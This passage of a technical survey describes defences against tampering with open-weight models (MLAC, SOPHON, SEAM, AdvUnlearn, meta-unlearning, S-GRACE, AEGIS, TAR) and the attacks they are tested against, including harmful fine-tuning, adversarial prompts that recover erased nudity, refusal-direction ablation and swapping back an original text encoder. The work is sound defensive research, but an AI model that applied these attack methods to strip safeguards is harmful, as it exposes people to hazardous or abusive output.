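where $\ell_d$ and $\ell_h$ are the ordinary training losses on the desired and harmful tasks, $D_d$ and $D_h$ are the data for each, and $\phi_K(\theta)$ is the copy after $K$ attack steps. The harmful part is a min-max problem. Tamirisa and colleagues, who adapted MLAC to large language models, later objected that this loss mostly raises the attacker's starting point.

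The test used BERT-tiny, a language model with about four million weights, and Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labelled with occupation and gender. The blocked task was identifying the person's gender, and the desired task was identifying their occupation. Both tasks use the same text, so the defender could not succeed just by making the model worse at reading biographies.

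Henderson and colleagues varied how much data the attacker had, from 20 to 200 labelled biographies, and how many training settings the attacker could try before keeping the best result. MLAC largely prevented the attacker from turning the model into a gender classifier, and the model could still classify occupations. They measured the attacker's effort in labelled data and left computing power to future work.

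### SOPHON and the problem of a loss without a limit

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to image models. It aimed to make fine-tuning the protected model for a forbidden task take at least as much effort as training a new model from scratch. The method alternates between two kinds of update. The first simulates several fine-tuning runs of 50 steps each, with randomly chosen learning rates and batch sizes, and adds up the errors measured after each step. It then uses the first-order approximation to change the original weights so that the fine-tuned copies do worse at the forbidden task. The second is ordinary training on the model's original task.

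Deng and colleagues found that maximising the copies' training loss, the obvious way to make them worse, often made the whole training run fail. In their examples, the loss jumped abruptly or stopped being a valid number. This happens for much the same reason that gradient ascent makes language models collapse. If a classifier gives probability $p$ to the correct class, its ordinary loss is $-\log p$, and the gradient with respect to the score for that class has size $1-p$. When $p$ has fallen to 0.01, the model is already failing at the task, yet the gradient is 0.99, close to its maximum.

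SOPHON replaces this loss with one of two others, which the defender minimises. The first, inverse cross-entropy, is $-\log(1-p)$. Its gradient for the correct class has size $p$, so it is already close to zero at $p=0.01$. The other measures how far the model's predictions are from an even spread over all $C$ classes. Its gradient for class $i$ is $p_i-1/C$, which is zero once the spread is even. Deng and colleagues used these two losses more than 200 times without seeing any instability.

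Inverse cross-entropy needs labels and targets only the task those labels define. For example, a defender could use it to stop a model from classifying faces by race while leaving it able to identify gender. The even-spread loss needs only the images and suppresses every classification task on them.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, need a different loss. Their normal training minimises the squared error between the noise they predict and the noise present, and maximising that error is unstable too. SOPHON instead trains the model to predict no noise on forbidden images, so it leaves them as noisy as before.

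The main classification experiment used CAFormer, an image model with 53.9 million weights, trained on ten easy classes of photographs. Deng and colleagues protected it against learning CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data, or 5,000 updates. The protected model reached 15.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the unprotected model, 62.7% for a model trained from scratch, and 10% for guessing. Protection lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 99.6% to 96.2%.

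A comparison with non-transferable learning suggests that the simulated attack was important. This older defence makes a model bad at the forbidden task but does not simulate fine-tuning. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 also started at about 10%, but the same 20 passes raised it to 84.4%, almost as high as the unprotected model's.

SOPHON gave similar results on four other image collections and with four other classifiers. The weakest of these classifiers reached 18.0% accuracy after the attack. For the diffusion model, the forbidden task was generating faces. The model's error after 20 passes was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

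These figures all come from an attacker using a relatively slow optimiser. When Deng and colleagues switched to Adam, the optimiser that SOPHON simulates, accuracy stayed at 10% for ten passes, or 2,500 updates, which is 50 times as many as in each simulated attack. Accuracy then rose to 23.2% after 15 passes, 50.2% after 20, and 75.6% after another 30. With a second optimiser, Adadelta, it reached 78.8%. Both final results are well above the accuracy of a model trained from scratch.

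SOPHON had therefore delayed the attacker. Deng and colleagues estimated that the attack took roughly ten times the effort, since fine-tuning took 40 to 50 passes through the data and training from scratch took three or four. By their own definition, an attacker who does better than training from scratch but worse than fine-tuning the original model has partly succeeded. The conference reviewers made the same point in a published note, and added that the paper covers only some of the ways to fine-tune a model. A tenfold increase also deters attackers less when the original effort is small, and an individual could easily run 50 passes through CIFAR-10 with a model of this size.

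Some of the results also suggest that the protected models still contained information about the forbidden task. At the two lowest learning rates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 1% throughout the attack. Random guessing would give 10%, so a model that scores only 1% must be using information about the correct class to avoid choosing it.

### What the small models left open

MLAC and SOPHON showed that a defender can train a model to resist fine-tuning on one task while still performing another, and that the resistance can last much longer than the simulated attack. But Llama-2-7B, a common test model for unlearning, is about 130 times the size of the largest model in either study, and at that scale even simulating a 50-step attack takes a lot of compute. Training a language model from scratch also costs far more than training a small classifier, so a defence could in principle raise an attacker's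 costs much further before training from scratch became cheaper.

Neither study tested a model that generates text. A classifier picks from a fixed list of answers, and the defender can push its accuracy down to chance. A language model's answers are open-ended, and an attacker can draw out hazardous knowledge with questions and instructions that the defender never trained on. Deng and colleagues said it was unclear whether their results would carry over to language. Their only tests with LoRA were preliminary and used an image model.

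The attackers also had limited resources. An attacker with 200 biographies reasonably represents someone with little data, but someone attacking an open-weight language model may have thousands of examples and time to try many settings.

### SEAM and damage as a deterrent

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took self-destruction more literally. They argue that earlier defences make harmful fine-tuning harder but leave the model trainable, so an attacker with a higher learning rate or more data can still succeed. Their method, SEAM, lets the attacker train the model but is meant to make that training destroy the model's general abilities. They make the same criticism of MLAC, but left MLAC out of their experiments because they regard TAR as its improved version.

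Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the training loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary, useful ones. An attacker's first step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_a$. For a small step, the loss on useful examples becomes

$$\ell_b(\theta-\eta g_a)\approx\ell_b(\theta)-\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert\cos(g_a,g_b)$$

When the cosine is negative, the useful loss rises, so learning the harmful material makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM trains for this with the loss

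$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ul}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{up}}(\theta)+\beta\cos(g_a,g_b)$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ul}}$, is gradient ascent on the harmful examples, with a logarithm to limit its side effects. It forces the attacker to train for more steps, which do more damage to the model. The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{up}}$, trains the model to refuse the same harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that this also preserved the model's general abilities, and that without it the model's performance fell close to guessing.

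Differentiating the cosine requires Hessian–vector products. SEAM estimates each one by moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ along the vector $v$ and seeing how much the gradient changes:

$$Hv\approx\frac{g(\theta+\epsilon v)-g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

Wang and colleagues proved that the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$, though rounding errors dominate when $\epsilon$ is tiny. They chose $\epsilon = 0.001$. Adding the cosine term roughly tripled SEAM's training time. The term describes only the attacker's first step, so experiments are needed to check whether the gradients remain opposed later in the attack.

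The main experiment protected the chat version of Llama-2-7B, using 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs and 4,000 ordinary instructions. Before any attack, SEAM lowered the model's average score on four general benchmarks only from 51.6 to 50.8, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as the original. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1,000 other harmful pairs for 250 steps. A classifier rated the harmfulness of its answers, with higher scores meaning more harmful. These are the averages over 20 runs:

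| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General score, undefended | General score, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

At the two highest learning rates, the model collapsed and produced strings of disconnected words, while at the lower rates it lost some ability but mostly kept refusing. The cosine term seems to cause the collapse. With $\beta$ a hundred times smaller, an attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 gave a harmfulness score of 67.5 and left the general score at 47.3.

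Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 while its general score stays above 30. They report that no attack in their main comparison achieved this, but three results elsewhere in the paper meet both conditions. When the defender had trained on seven categories of harm and the attacker used the others, the weakest attack produced a model that scored 11.7 for harmfulness and 49.7 for general ability. The Llama 3 models with eight and three billion weights were also compromised at one learning rate each, with harmfulness scores of 12.6 and 17.5. All three harmfulness scores are far below those of the undefended models. On the eight-billion model, however, the protection itself reduced general ability more, lowering the score from 61.5 to 55.2 before any attack.

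The more serious challenge is an attacker who tries to preserve the model's abilities. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding ordinary instruction data to the attacker's objective with increasing weight. This made the attack less effective on the undefended model, but on the SEAM model, harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4 and the general score from 42.7 to 44.6. At the highest weight they tried, the harmfulness score was just below their own threshold and still rising. They suggest further research on such attacks.

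They also tried to repair a collapsed model with 10,000 examples and 50 passes of training, and its general score barely moved. The difficulty of repair offers limited protection, because an attacker who ruins one copy of an open-weight model loses only that run and can download another copy and try a gentler setting. The deterrent is therefore only as strong as SEAM's resistance to the best setting an attacker can find, so the results near the threshold are more informative than the complete collapses.

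An attacker can also avoid fine-tuning. Researchers have found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the internal activations, and that editing the weights to remove this direction stops the model from refusing. The edit succeeded on 99% of harmful requests with the original Llama-2 and on 98% with the SEAM version. SEAM's trap works only against attackers who follow the harmful gradient, which this edit does not use. Further training on 500 examples of more varied refusals reduced the edit's success rate to 36%.

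## Removing concepts from image generators under attack, 2024 to 2026

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from captioned pictures, many of them taken from the internet, and can therefore produce nude images, copyrighted characters and imitations of particular artists. Developers of early generators added filters to block unwanted images, but the models could still produce them, and users found ways round the filters. Concept erasure, which is unlearning for these generators, changes the model's weights so that it stops drawing something, such as nudity or Van Gogh's style, even when a user asks for it.

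Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model that starts from random noise and turns it into an image over a series of steps. At each step, a network called the U-Net estimates the noise in the current image, and the program removes some of it. A separate text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that influence the U-Net's estimate. Let $\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)$ be the estimate that a model with weights $\theta$ makes for a noisy image $x_t$ and a prompt $c$, and let $\varnothing$ be an empty prompt. The prompt's contribution is $\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)$, which generators normally amplify so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

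Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a common erasure method from 2023, reverses that contribution. For a concept $c_e$, it trains the model until its estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c_e)$ matches

$$\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big]$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original weights and $\eta>0$ sets the strength. A prompt for nudity then steers the picture away from nudity. The forget set contains only prompts, because the original model generates the noisy images needed for training.

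### AdvUnlearn and the prompts that still work

ESD's erasure depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. After ESD had removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an attack that optimises the wording still obtained nude images from 73.2% of test prompts. AdvUnlearn, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, searches for such prompts during training and erases the concept there too. Its two-level problem is

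$$\min_\theta\;\ell_{\mathrm{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid\tilde c)\big\rVert^2$$

$$\text{where}\quad c^*\in\arg\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c')-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid c_e)\big\rVert^2$$

The inner level searches for a prompt $c^*$, close to the original prompt, that makes the current model respond as the original model did to the erased concept. The outer level applies the ESD loss to that prompt. The term weighted by $\gamma$ keeps the model's responses to harmless prompts $\tilde c$ close to those of the original model. The attacker changes only the input, so the inner loop does not need to fine-tune a copy of the model. The attacker's and defender's losses are not exact opposites, so the problem is bi-level but not min-max.

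Each of the 1,000 rounds starts with a random embedding placed in front of the concept's own embedding and improves it over 30 gradient steps. The defender then updates the weights once. The harmless prompts are 243 phrases such as "a photo of" followed by an object. A language model first removed any that might evoke the erased concept. Without this filter, the attack success rate on nudity was 38.0% instead of 21.1%.

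Zhang and colleagues compared training the U-Net, as most erasure methods do, with training the text encoder. The text encoder is smaller, so it should train faster, and other generators can reuse it. Earlier research had also found that it controls much of a picture's content. The table gives their results for nudity. The attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, optimises prompts with a different loss from the attack that AdvUnlearn simulates. FID measures the statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.

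| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial prompts, no retain term | U-Net | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

On the U-Net, the retain term restored image quality but removed most of the robustness gained from the adversarial prompts. Training the text encoder gave a much better compromise between quality and robustness. The ESD version of the encoder resisted the attack even better but produced far worse images, and a generator that draws everything badly is hard to attack. Only 2.1% of attacks succeeded against EraseDiff, another erasure method, but its FID was 233 and it produced similar images whatever the prompt.

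AdvUnlearn did better on narrower concepts. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time for Van Gogh's style, compared with 36% for ESD, and 6% of the time for churches, compared with 60% for ESD. AdvUnlearn's FIDs were 17.0 for Van Gogh's style and 18.1 for churches. Training only the encoder's first layer gave satisfactory results for styles and objects, but nudity required training many more layers. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 made the pictures match their prompts better but increased attack success on nudity from 13.2% to 36.6%.

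Zhang and colleagues also moved the trained encoder into other generators without further training. Attack success fell from 95.7% to 16.2% on the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.1% to 61.3% on the more distantly related DreamShaper. Swappable encoders are a drawback when the weights are public, because AdvUnlearn leaves the U-Net unchanged and anyone can recover the original generator by restoring the original encoder.

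An attack called circumventing concept erasure (CCE) learns a new embedding from example images of the erased concept, without changing the model's weights. The embedding doesn't have to correspond to an actual word. The attack succeeded in 39.4% of tests on nudity and 28% on Van Gogh. Success doesn't prove that the concept was still in the model, because the technique can also teach a generator to draw objects that were absent from its training data. Lynch and colleagues' relearning experiments on Harry Potter had the same ambiguity.

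### Meta-unlearning and fine-tuning on the erased concept

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, by Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the released generator on pictures of the erased concept. Erasing nudity leaves related concepts such as skin in the model, and Gao and colleagues argue that these make relearning easier. They therefore designed their method to slow relearning and to make the attacker's fine-tuning damage the concepts that remain in the model.

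Let $\phi$ be the weights after the simulated attack, $D_a$ the attacker's pictures of the erased concept, $D_r$ the retain set, and $\ell$ the ordinary diffusion training loss. The meta-objective, which the defender minimises alongside an ordinary erasure loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{meta}}=-\ell(\phi;D_a)-\zeta\,\big[\ell(\phi;D_r)-\ell(\theta;D_r)\big]$$

The first part rewards weights from which the attacked model still draws the erased concept badly. The bracket measures how much the attack has harmed retained concepts, and $\zeta$ sets the reward for that harm. For one attack step of size $\tau$, with $g_a$ and $g_r$ as the gradients of $\ell$ on $D_a$ and $D_r$ at the released weights, the expression is approximately

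$$-\ell(\theta;D_a)+\tau\lVert g_a\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\,g_a\cdot g_r$$

Minimising $\lVert g_a\rVert^2$ flattens the loss around the released weights, so the attacker learns slowly at first. Minimising $g_a\cdot g_r$ pushes the two gradients in opposite directions, so that relearning damages retained concepts, as it does in SEAM. The remaining term raises the attacker's starting loss by maximising the squared error, which Deng and colleagues found unstable in SOPHON's diffusion experiments. Gao and colleagues weighted their meta-objective by 0.05 or 0.1 when they trained it together with ESD.

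The defender computes the outer gradient by differentiating through the simulated attack, without the first-order approximation. The defender can add the meta-objective to most existing erasure methods. For methods that edit the weights with a direct formula, the defender erases the concept first and then trains on the meta-objective.

The main test applied the meta-objective to six versions of nudity erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three were variants of ESD, and the others were SDD, UCE and RECE. SDD trains the model to treat the concept as an empty prompt. UCE edits the U-Net's attention weights by formula, and RECE extends it by repeatedly finding and erasing embeddings that still evoke the concept. The attacker's training pictures came from a different generator, FLUX.1, so the defender had not seen them. Each entry below is the percentage of nude images, first for ordinary erasure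 and then with the meta-objective. The original model produced 97.2%.

| Erasure method | Before the attack | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, part of U-Net, weak | 6.3 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 8.5 | 21.8 / 13.4 | 34.5 / 26.1 |
| ESD, part of U-Net, strong | 3.5 / 0.0 | 26.8 / 3.5 | 38.7 / 19.0 | 33.8 / 26.8 |
| ESD, whole U-Net, strong | 6.3 / 0.0 | 32.4 / 2.1 | 56.3 / 26.1 | 55.6 / 33.1 |
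| SDD | 1.4 / 0.0 | 33.1 / 20.4 | 57.0 / 45.1 | 54.2 / 48.6 |
| UCE | 16.9 / 1.4 | 36.6 / 24.7 | 44.4 / 28.2 | 36.6 / 25.4 |
| RECE | 4.9 / 4.2 | 16.2 / 7.0 | 19.7 / 10.6 | 22.5 / 13.4 |

The meta-objective helped in every case, but its effect weakened as the attack went on. Averaged over the six methods, it reduced the share of nude images from 27.3% to 11.0% after 50 steps, and from 39.6% to 28.9% after 300. Much of the benefit was therefore delay, and anyone who can fine-tune an image generator can easily run 300 steps. Any loss of image quality was modest. FID rose from 17.6 to 19.2 with UCE, for instance, and fell from 21.4 to 18.5 with ESD on the whole U-Net.

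The evidence for self-destruction is weaker. Gao and colleagues tracked the product of the two gradients while training a UCE-based model and saw a noisy downward trend. They then fine-tuned the model on nude images and prompted it for a picture of a woman. After one step the picture had no human features. Over the next eleven steps the model regained some of its ability to draw women, though the quality stayed low. Fine-tuning on harmless pictures of animals, furniture and houses did not cause this collapse.

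All of these attacks used a learning rate of 0.00001, so it is unclear whether larger steps would cancel the protection, as they do in the two-weight model. Lengthening the simulated attack from one step to five did not help, and the share of nude images after the real attack rose from 26.8% to 32.4%. For copyrighted characters, artists' styles and the larger generator SDXL, the only evidence is example pictures, in which the meta-unlearned models did not reproduce the erased material after 100 steps.

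### Whether either defence covers the other threat

AdvUnlearn trains a generator to resist hostile prompts, while meta-unlearning trains it to resist hostile fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn only against attacks through prompts and embeddings, so their results provide little evidence about relearning. Gao and colleagues write that models hardened against prompts, including those from AdvUnlearn, can still relearn the removed concepts, but the prompt-hardened method they tested was RECE, not AdvUnlearn.

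RECE relearned more slowly than the other methods. After 300 steps, the ordinary RECE model produced nude images 22.5% of the time, and the other five methods all did so more often, even with the meta-objective. Hardening against prompts may therefore give some protection against fine-tuning, but the comparison can't establish this because the six methods differ in many other ways. It does show that the choice of erasure method can matter as much as the simulated attack.

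In the only test of how meta-unlearning affects resistance to adversarial prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 64.8% of prompts against the ordinary RECE model and 62.7% against RECE with the meta-objective added. Meta-unlearning therefore preserved RECE's resistance without noticeably improving it. The combined model had the best result after 300 steps of fine-tuning, but it failed against most of the adversarial prompts.

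### Better targets and cheaper searches

With a 30-step attack search, AdvUnlearn took 79 seconds per round on one graphics processor, or about 22 hours for the full 1,000 rounds. A single-step search cut each round to 12 seconds but raised the attack success rate on nudity from 21.1% to 28.9%.

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) attributes this trade-off to random sampling. To judge how well an embedding evokes a concept, the defender should average the U-Net's error over many noise levels, but doing so at every step takes too much computation. AdvUnlearn uses one random sample per step, and another method, R.A.C.E, uses the same sample throughout the search. Yin and colleagues found that embeddings from these searches often produced images that did not closely match the target concept, in which case the defender erases the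 wrong thing.

Their method, S-GRACE, keeps the single sample and adds a measure of meaning. It searches for an embedding $c'$ that minimises

$$\lVert n-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c')\rVert^2+\lambda\,\big[1-\mathrm{sim}\big(T(c_e),T(c')\big)\big]$$

$n$ is the noise in the sample, $T$ is the original text encoder, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The second term keeps the embedding close in meaning to the concept. S-GRACE then trains the text encoder to move these embeddings away from the concept while keeping some similarity to their original meaning, so that the model draws something related instead. It also holds the embeddings of neighbouring prompts, which GPT-4 generates, at their original values. This second stage does not need to run the large U-Net.

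In one timing comparison, S-GRACE erased a concept in four minutes using 32 adversarial embeddings, while AdvUnlearn took 1,170 minutes. The UnlearnDiffAtk attack succeeded on 12.7% of nudity prompts against S-GRACE and 21.1% against AdvUnlearn, with almost identical FID at 15.0. However, S-GRACE's guidance needs careful tuning. Attack success was 73.9% with $\lambda=0$ and 37.3% with $\lambda=0.5$, and the chosen value was 0.1.

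Broader concepts remained difficult to erase, and the same attack succeeded 37.6% of the time for violence and 73.5% for illegal activity. In both cases the inner search kept finding embeddings that missed the concept, which left the outer level with little to erase. Yin and colleagues also tested CCE on nudity. It succeeded 59.9% of the time against S-GRACE and 57.8% against AdvUnlearn, well above the 39.4% reported in AdvUnlearn's own paper. STEREO, which trains against embeddings found by CCE, limited CCE to 5.6% but took 40 minutes. S-GRACE and AdvUnlearn change only the text encoder, so anyone who restores the original encoder removes their protection.

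*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the choice of concept prompt. Erasing "nudity" with ESD clearly changed the model's responses to "naked", but had little effect on its responses to "sexual" or "erotic". A single word may lie far from the centre of the group of meanings that an attacker can use. AEGIS therefore searches for two embeddings. One is an adversarial prompt, as in AdvUnlearn. The other, the adversarial erasure target, approximates the centre of the concept in both the original and the current model, and replaces $c_e$ in the ESD formula. This trains the model's response to the adversarial prompt away from the whole group of meanings. To save time, each round updates both embeddings by only one step.

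AEGIS trains the U-Net and uses no retain set. It tries to keep the weights near their original values with the penalty $\tfrac12\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, whose gradient is $g_r=\theta-\theta_0$. When the erasure gradient $g_e$ conflicts with $g_r$, the update uses

$$g_e-\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

With $\omega=1$, this removes the part of the erasure step that would move the weights further from where they started. A smaller $\omega$ removes less of it, and the method keeps $\omega$ small early in training so that erasure can begin. The theorems offer little assurance for a real generator. One assumes a convex erasure loss, which neural networks do not have. Another requires the retention loss to have a curvature of at least $2/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The curvature of this penalty is 1, so $\alpha$ would have to be at least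 2, but the experiments used 0.00001.

UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 8.5% of nudity prompts against AEGIS, whose FID of 17.4 was close to the original model's 16.7. Li and colleagues list a 64.8% success rate against AdvUnlearn, which makes AEGIS better by about 56 percentage points. However, that rate is for AdvUnlearn's weaker U-Net version, while the FID listed beside it is for the text-encoder version. The rate for the text-encoder version is 21.1%, which reduces the improvement to about 13 points. Comparisons with other methods are also uncertain, since the same type of attack on STEREO succeeded 14.1% of the time in Li and colleagues' tests and 31.0% in Yin and colleagues'.

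## Training a language model against simulated fine-tuning: TAR, 2024

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) brought the copy-and-train procedure of MLAC and SOPHON to a language model with eight billion weights. Tamirisa and colleagues released it in August 2024 and published a revised version at a conference in 2025. Mantas Mazeika, who presented the work in October 2024, gave Llama-2 as the motivating example. Its safeguards held up well against hostile prompts, but a few steps of fine-tuning removed them, and he believed this had happened within a week of the model's release. Tamirisa and colleagues also cite tort law as a motive, since it requires developers to take reasonable care and could make them liable if anyone can easily adapt their model to cause serious harm.

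### The attacker and the initial safeguard

Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights and can run about 500 fine-tuning steps, and they leave hostile prompts out of the threat model. For hazardous knowledge, they measure safety by the model's errors on one of the three WMDP subjects, and usefulness by its accuracy on MMLU, excluding the MMLU subjects related to the WMDP subject being removed. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant only if it holds against a broad range of strong attacks, and many of their test attacks differ from those they simulate in training.

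Training has two stages. The first is ordinary unlearning, which makes no attempt to resist attack. The method they chose, Random Mapping, resembles RMU but gives each token (a word or piece of a word) its own random vector and works on every layer rather than one. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\Big[1-\big|\cos\big(h_\theta(x),r(x)\big)\big|\Big]+\ell_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta;D_r)$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's activations on text $x$, $r(x)$ is the random vectors for its tokens, and $\ell_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary training loss. The first term reaches zero when every activation lies along its assigned vector, so that it no longer reflects the meaning of the text.

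Random Mapping alone is easy to undo. In an earlier version of the paper, the method lowered accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 70.5% to 27.3%, but the test attacks then raised it to 59.4% on average.

### One round of training

The second stage consists of 750 rounds, each with a simulated attack followed by one update to the real model. For biology, the defender has six simulated attackers, one for each combination of three kinds of training data and two learning rates. The first kind is about 7,600 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, that a language model had labelled as cell biology. The second comes from Camel, another biology dataset. With the third, the attacker starts on harmless retain-set text and switches to the cell-biology passages partway through, on average after two-thirds of the run. All six attackers train every weight in the model for 64 steps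 with the same optimiser.

The defender gives the simulated attacker 80% of the hazardous text and keeps the other 20% for measuring the result. Earlier research had found that first-order meta-learning worked less well without this separation.

A round begins with the current weights $\theta$ and a batch $x$ of the reserved text. The defender picks an attacker at random and trains a temporary copy of the model, which passes through the weights $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots,\phi_{64}$. At intervals, for example every fourth step, the defender calculates the tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ of the copy on $x$ and adds its gradient to a running total. If $S$ is the set of steps measured, the average is

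$$g_{\mathrm{TR}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\phi_k;x)$$

One simulated run can therefore stand in for attacks of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps. Running each attack separately would take 544 steps instead of 64. The attacks are not independent, since they all follow the same path, but Tamirisa and colleagues accept this to save time.

The defender then discards the copy and returns to $\theta$ to calculate the gradient $g_r$ of the retain loss,

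$$\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)=\ell_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta;x_r)+\lVert h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\theta_0}(x_r)\rVert^2$$

on a batch $x_r$ of retain-set text, where $\theta_0$ denotes the weights at the end of the first stage. The second term keeps the model's activations on harmless text close to what they were before the adversarial training began. This is a tighter constraint than preserving the output alone, because a model can reach the same output through very different activations. The retain set combines biology passages from outside cell biology with general instructions and answers.

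Finally, the defender combines the two gradients into one update:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big(\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,g_{\mathrm{TR}}+\lambda_r\,g_r\big)$$

The update uses the first-order approximation. The weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is 4 for biology and cybersecurity and 3 for chemistry, and $\lambda_r$ is always 1. An adaptive optimiser also rescales the update.

Tamirisa and colleagues do not give the training time, but the number of steps gives some idea of how much computation the method needs. Over 750 rounds, the simulated attackers take 48,000 steps, 96 times as many as in one 500-step attack. The defender has to do this once for each model, but one successful attacker can share the result with everybody else. Because memory is limited and each simulated attacker needs its own optimiser, the defender also has to move the main optimiser's data off the graphics processors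 before every attack. Tamirisa and colleagues name the computation needed for larger models as one of the method's main limits.

### Why the defender maximises uncertainty

In MLAC, the defender tries to raise the attacker's loss. For a language model this is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with this. One was that training could diverge, as Deng and colleagues had also found with SOPHON. They therefore capped the loss at 11.76, the natural logarithm of 128,256, which is the number of tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. A model that gives every token the same probability has this loss.

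The cap did not solve the second problem. Plots of the loss during the simulated attacks showed that the defender had learned to make it jump in the first few steps, but it was low again for the rest of the run. An attacker only had to keep training past the jump. The defender had mostly moved the attack's starting point, which in the two-weight model delays the attacker by very few steps.

TAR uses a different loss for the defender. At each position in the text, it is

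$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}=\sum_{v}p_v\log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the attacked model gives to token $v$. This is the negative of the entropy, so minimising it makes the model as uncertain as possible about the next token. The simulated attacker still minimises cross-entropy. With the new loss, the plots looked quite different. The attacker's early steps were again the first to be affected, but as the rounds went on the loss rose at later steps too, until it was high at all 64. Mazeika added that the defender's own training was more stable.

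Part of the reason is that a model can have a high cross-entropy because it is confident in the wrong token, a mistake that a little training may correct. If the model spreads its predictions evenly, its cross-entropy is 11.76 on any text, so keeping the entropy at its maximum also prevents the attacker's loss from falling. The new loss also has a better-behaved gradient. With respect to the model's score for token $v$, the gradient is $p_v(\log p_v+H)$, where $H$ is the entropy, and it is zero once the predictions are even. SOPHON's even-spread loss has the same property. None of this guarantees that a first-order update will keep the loss high throughout an attack, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

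A comparison of accuracy supports the same conclusion. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC to language models, using the capped cross-entropy. Its accuracy on biology after attack averaged 50.6%, compared with 35.2% for TAR, and its MMLU score was lower than TAR's. They also adapted SOPHON, but it never produced a usable model, with MMLU scores between 23% and 27%. However, that adaptation used SOPHON's inverse cross-entropy loss rather than its even-spread loss, which is more similar to TAR's.

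Maximising entropy without the simulated attacker gives little protection against fine-tuning attacks. One of the paper's baselines trained the model directly to be uncertain on the forget set, and the model's biology accuracy rose from 33.2% to 65.8% after the attacks.

The length of the simulated attack also matters. The earlier version of the paper compared simulations of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each model for 1,000 steps. Longer simulations generally kept the attacker's loss high for longer. With 64 steps, the loss stopped falling after about 200 steps of the real attack and never went below 7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 1,100 for the correct token. Against LLMU, an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, the same attack brought the loss close to an undefended model's in fewer than 20 steps. TAR can therefore resist attacks more than 15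 times as long as those it simulates, at least when the real attacker uses a similar learning rate.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

In the conference version, Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology model against 26 attacks, and the chemistry and cybersecurity models against 24 each. They ran each attack three times, for 500 steps by default, and averaged the results. The attacks differed in their data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and in whether they trained all the weights or only a LoRA add-on. All figures in the table are percentages.

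| Subject | Model | MMLU before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
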